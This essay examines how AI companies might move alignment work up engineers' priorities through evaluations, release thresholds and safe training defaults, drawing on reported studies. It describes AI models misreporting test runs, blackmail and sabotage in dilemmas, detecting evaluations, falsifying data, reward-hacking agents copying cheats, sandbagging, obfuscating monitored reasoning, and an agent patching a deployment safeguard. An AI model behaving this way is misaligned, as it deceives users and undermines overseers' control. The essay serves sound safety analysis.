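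In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that part of the report in October and agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

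A low risk rating is worrying if it depends on models being limited, because the risk will rise as models improve unless alignment work catches up.

A risk report can also miss what nobody thought to examine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's first report, in February, overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic later corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low", and it deserves some credit for publishing the correction. METR's outside review adds pressure to get the evidence right, but METR can't stop a release if it disagrees.

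### Worried employees in a race

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

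People who disagree with their employer are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. But the companies' replies suggest that the concern is real. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It added that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

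Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard problem from game theory to explain why the chief executives don't just slow down, even if they share some of these fears. In the invented example below, each number shows how good the outcome is for one company, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
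| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is better off racing. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This explains why AI executives and researchers have asked governments, rivals and other outsiders to impose restraint on everyone, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

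The example makes the companies look more helpless than they are. In a real race, a company can slow down a little, or for a few weeks, without losing everything. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated safety incidents. A company that can do this after an incident could also reserve more computing power for alignment work beforehand. Its leaders' worry doesn't prove that they would make that sacrifice, and they can call for rules that bind everyone while giving up little in the meantime.

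According to Mills, staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would avoid some dangers of public release, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Employees would still use the model to write code and do research, where it could cause harm before it reached any pre-release checks. The Future of Life Institute had already recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access to a model.

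## Which of these methods would move alignment work up an ML engineer's list?

When a test can detect the problem, the methods most likely to move alignment work up an ML engineer's list are an evaluation that runs throughout training, a safe default and a release threshold. A course or a memo would probably do little alone. This is an inference from evidence on software teams, because no study seems to have compared these methods among ML engineers. Nobody can yet write a reliable test for some of the worst alignment failures, and research on those needs time, staff and computing power that can't be diverted to the next release.

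### Six weeks before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks. When users ask it to fix their code, it sometimes says it has run the tests when it hasn't. An ML engineer notices this in a handful of conversations. The engineer's list for that week already includes making the model faster, which the launch announcement will mention, and nobody has asked for work on the false reports.

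Companies can measure this problem and reduce it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of coding tasks chosen to elicit such claims from models. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

The table shows what each method might change for the engineer in the invented example.

| Method | What changes that week | Who pays |
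|---|---|---|
| Course | The engineer spends a day learning why models mislead and how to train them not to | The team, which loses a day |
| Memo | The head of research writes that honesty comes first, and the list stays the same | Almost nobody |
| Evaluation on every checkpoint | A chart shows false reports rising after a change to the training data | The computing budget, and whoever reads the results |
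| Safe default | The training system gives no reward for an answer that claims a test the log doesn't contain | The team that builds and maintains the training system |
| Release threshold | The model can't launch if more than 1% of its reports are false | The product team, if the date slips |
| Bonus | Part of the team's pay depends on the rate of false reports | The company, in money and in features not built |
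| Legal duty | The legal department asks for documented test results | The company, and customers who wait longer |

The course could be more useful than it looks, because an engineer who notices that a model misleads users may not know how to stop it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to stop a model from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, sabotage a rival AI's work. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. An engineer who learned this on a course might avoid weeks of failed attempts, but would still need time to try the method and a reason to prioritise it over speed.

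A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Testing each checkpoint is a form of shifting left, and it should have the same advantage as Facebook's warnings in code review, because the people who made the latest change still remember it. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including the misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. But Kutasov and colleagues say the main improvements to safety training came after Claude 4, so finding a problem during training doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed before release.

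A release threshold, like an error budget, would give the product manager a reason to want the false reports fixed. AI companies already use such thresholds internally. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of its models as agents. A review that short fits easily into a six-week schedule. OpenAI had a much longer delay after its agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

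The bonus and the legal duty would probably act too slowly to change the engineer's priorities this week, unless the company had already turned them into an evaluation or a threshold. They could still be the reason the company has one.

### A default that was missing

Training pipelines could have safe defaults like those in Android, as an error at Anthropic shows. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people monitor it for signs of bad intentions. If the program that scores a model's answers during training can also see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing.

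Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. Anthropic had also found a separate, much smaller error of this kind in one of those models.

Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. One such check would be to change only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and see whether the score changes.

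The larger error affected about 8% of episodes, so checking 100 random episodes would almost certainly have caught it; the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A scoring system that never receives the reasoning would presumably prevent both errors without relying on engineers to remember anything. Anthropic says little of its safety case depends on monitoring this reasoning, which may explain why the task stayed low on the list.

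### What a test of behaviour can miss

The software analogy works well for a false claim about running tests, because a program can compare the model's message with the log. But a model could leave out an awkward result, or use only true sentences to give a manager an over-optimistic impression. Whether that counts as misleading depends on what the manager needed to know, and reviewers may disagree.

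Alignment failures also have to be checked for differently. Google's compiler rule covers every input a database query could receive because it checks how the program builds the query. Nobody can yet examine a large model in a way that guarantees it won't mislead anyone, so the team has to sample its behaviour and estimate how often it fails.

Suppose the model makes false reports in two of 200 test runs. That is exactly 1%, the most the company allows. Luck could easily have affected the result, however. The Clopper–Pearson method, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to harmful answers, finds the highest true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with so few failures. For a 95% confidence interval, this is the rate at which two or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time:

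(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ + 200*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹ + 19,900*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁸ = 0.025.

The solution is about 3.6%, so the model could be misleading users more than three times as often as the threshold permits.

A lenient gate would pass any model with no more than two failures in 200 runs. It would pass a model with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, about 24% of the time. A strict gate would require the upper end of the interval to be below 1%, but it can reject models whose true rate is within the limit. The next table shows how often a strict gate would pass a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit.

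| Test runs | Most failures a strict gate allows | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Even zero failures is not enough | 0% |
| 368 | 0 | 16% |
| 720 | 2 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 19 | 88% |

With only a few hundred runs, the company has to choose between passing many bad models and blocking many good ones. More runs cost more money and take longer to check. At three minutes each, checking 3,000 runs would take one engineer 150 hours, or most of a month. A program or another model can do much of the checking, but someone then has to test the checker.

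These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble what users do. Running a few questions many times gives less information than the same number of independent runs, but trying each question only a few times can miss failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of question-model pairs produced no failure in three attempts. A model that fails a question one time in five would pass all three attempts about half the time.

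Much rarer failures matter when a model has many users. People query models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), so a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen thousands of times a day. A test with 3,000 runs would almost certainly miss it.

Researchers are looking for ways to estimate such rates with fewer resources. Angell and colleagues create a less safe version of the model, which fails more often, and use its failures to estimate the original model's rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) takes a related approach, and its estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of 41 cases. That is useful for telling a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million problem, but too imprecise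 to decide whether a model's failure rate is just above or below 1%.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a software vulnerability, a model might behave better when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use to see how well the models could tell them apart. Given one of each, the models would have picked out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers compared older and newer models from three companies, and each company's newest model did best.

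This shows only what models can do when asked. There is also evidence that they think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from voicing such suspicions in 20% of cases to 80% during its training.

In 2026 the evaluation group Apollo Research spent three days testing GPT-6 Astra for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, however, references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

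Recognising a test may matter less than this suggests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. OpenAI also had Astra and Sol redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The gap was about as large when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had said it suspected a test. But excluding those cases only helps if models voice their suspicions, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model doesn't always do so.

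Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only two of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute couldn't tell how much that affected its actions. The drop still suggests that a specific instruction can work very well on a model, as specific written principles did for coding agents.

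### Training towards the test

An engineer with six weeks to meet a threshold has an obvious shortcut: training the model on situations that closely resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that this reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on a broader set of tests that the training had not imitated. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test, but in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

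A different kind of training did better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These were quite unlike the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. Training on them improved the test score by about the same amount with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader tests. An engineer whose bonus depended on the original test would have had no financial reason to prefer this method, since both methods scored about the same on it.

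A company can reduce the temptation by keeping some tests hidden, or by writing them after training ends. OpenAI wrote one after training to see how models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" message. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Nobody could have trained Astra on that test, so its lower rate is more convincing than a good score on an old test. The test loses this advantage once engineers start using it to improve the next model, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

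### Repairs and open research

Much alignment work is now close to ordinary engineering. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the user wants). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on small models and sharing the results.

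The agents reduced all ten problems, including on tests they had never seen. Their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems the researchers tackled. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

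Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not including the processors that train the models. The team with the false reports could afford that without moving its release date. It needs a good, varied set of tests, because agents that worked towards a single test didn't produce improvements that carried over to others.

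Chen and colleagues excluded problems where people can't easily judge success, such as how to supervise an AI that is better than its supervisors at the task. The decline in monitoring is another such problem. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions about their written reasoning, such as thinking about something unrelated while solving a problem. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control could hide its intentions from people who monitor its reasoning. OpenAI has not established why the ability grew or whether it can reverse the change.

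I expect defaults and gates to work mainly for problems with a known test and a plausible repair. A release threshold could delay a launch until someone solves an open research problem, but it can't ensure a quick solution, and if nobody knows how long the work will take, the pressure to waive the threshold will be intense. Open research needs a fixed share of computing power and researchers whose performance reviews don't depend on the next launch. The company's leaders have to give up some capability work to provide both. The breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that a promise to provide them also needs a yearly schedule and an outsider who checks it.

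Open research still affects the engineer's list in the long run. Once researchers find a way to detect a new kind of deception, engineers can run that test on every checkpoint. Research problems keep becoming engineering tasks in this way, and a company that funds only repairs will eventually run out of new tests.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Coding agents would do much of the repair work, and they often work with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents influence each other, with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

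In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier code, which a program marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All the agents had the same written rule, but what the system had accepted influenced them much more than the rule did.

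Among agents that had not seen a cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a method, and that a rejection removes the permission but leaves working code to copy. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

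Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also carried over to the next problem. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, so starting new sessions may be an easy precaution.

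These results probably exaggerate how often cheating would spread at work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and none of the tasks could be completed honestly. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that in a real incident, the agents that found others' bad ideas may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

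Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining the theorem's symbols. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fake ones and learned from them.

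The team with the false reports faces the same danger. If one agent trains the model to recognise the evaluation's questions, the score will improve, and the other agents will see that the method worked. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, some by building training data that imitated the test. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and sharing honest agents' warnings before then.

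The agents shouldn't be able to change the gate either. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to deploy unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed only reviewed code, so Astra added an exception to the deployment script and tried again.

### Objections to relying on gates and defaults

Critics argue that gates will reward models that look safe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, which lets companies present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice researchers call "safetywashing". The paper also warns that models may deliberately underperform to pass.

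This is a good reason to treat a pass as weak evidence. A failure is much more informative, since a model that misleads users even in an easy, recognisable test has a problem that needs fixing. Having no test isn't safer, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update. Hidden tests and outside testers would help, provided the testers get more than three days.

Another objection is that rivals may not adopt the same gates. How serious this is depends on how much time and compute the gates take. A check on the training pipeline that takes two person-weeks, or a review that takes a day, is unlikely to decide a race. OpenAI adopted a more demanding safeguard, monitoring Astra's use of tools for misbehaviour, even though it says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this has a "significant compute cost". The objection is more serious for a threshold that could delay a release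 for months, as the weakened pledges to pause suggest, but that is no reason to put off the less demanding measures.

The objection I find most persuasive is that training engineers may matter more in alignment than in software security, because alignment has so few tools. A web developer can use a safe database library without understanding injection attacks, but an ML engineer who wants a more honest model often has no such library and has to know that training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem. Somebody also has to notice a new failure before anyone can write a test for it, as the engineer did with the false reports. So ML engineers probably need more training than the software evidence alone suggests. It would be most useful just before they have time to apply it, and for the people who design the evaluations and the training data.
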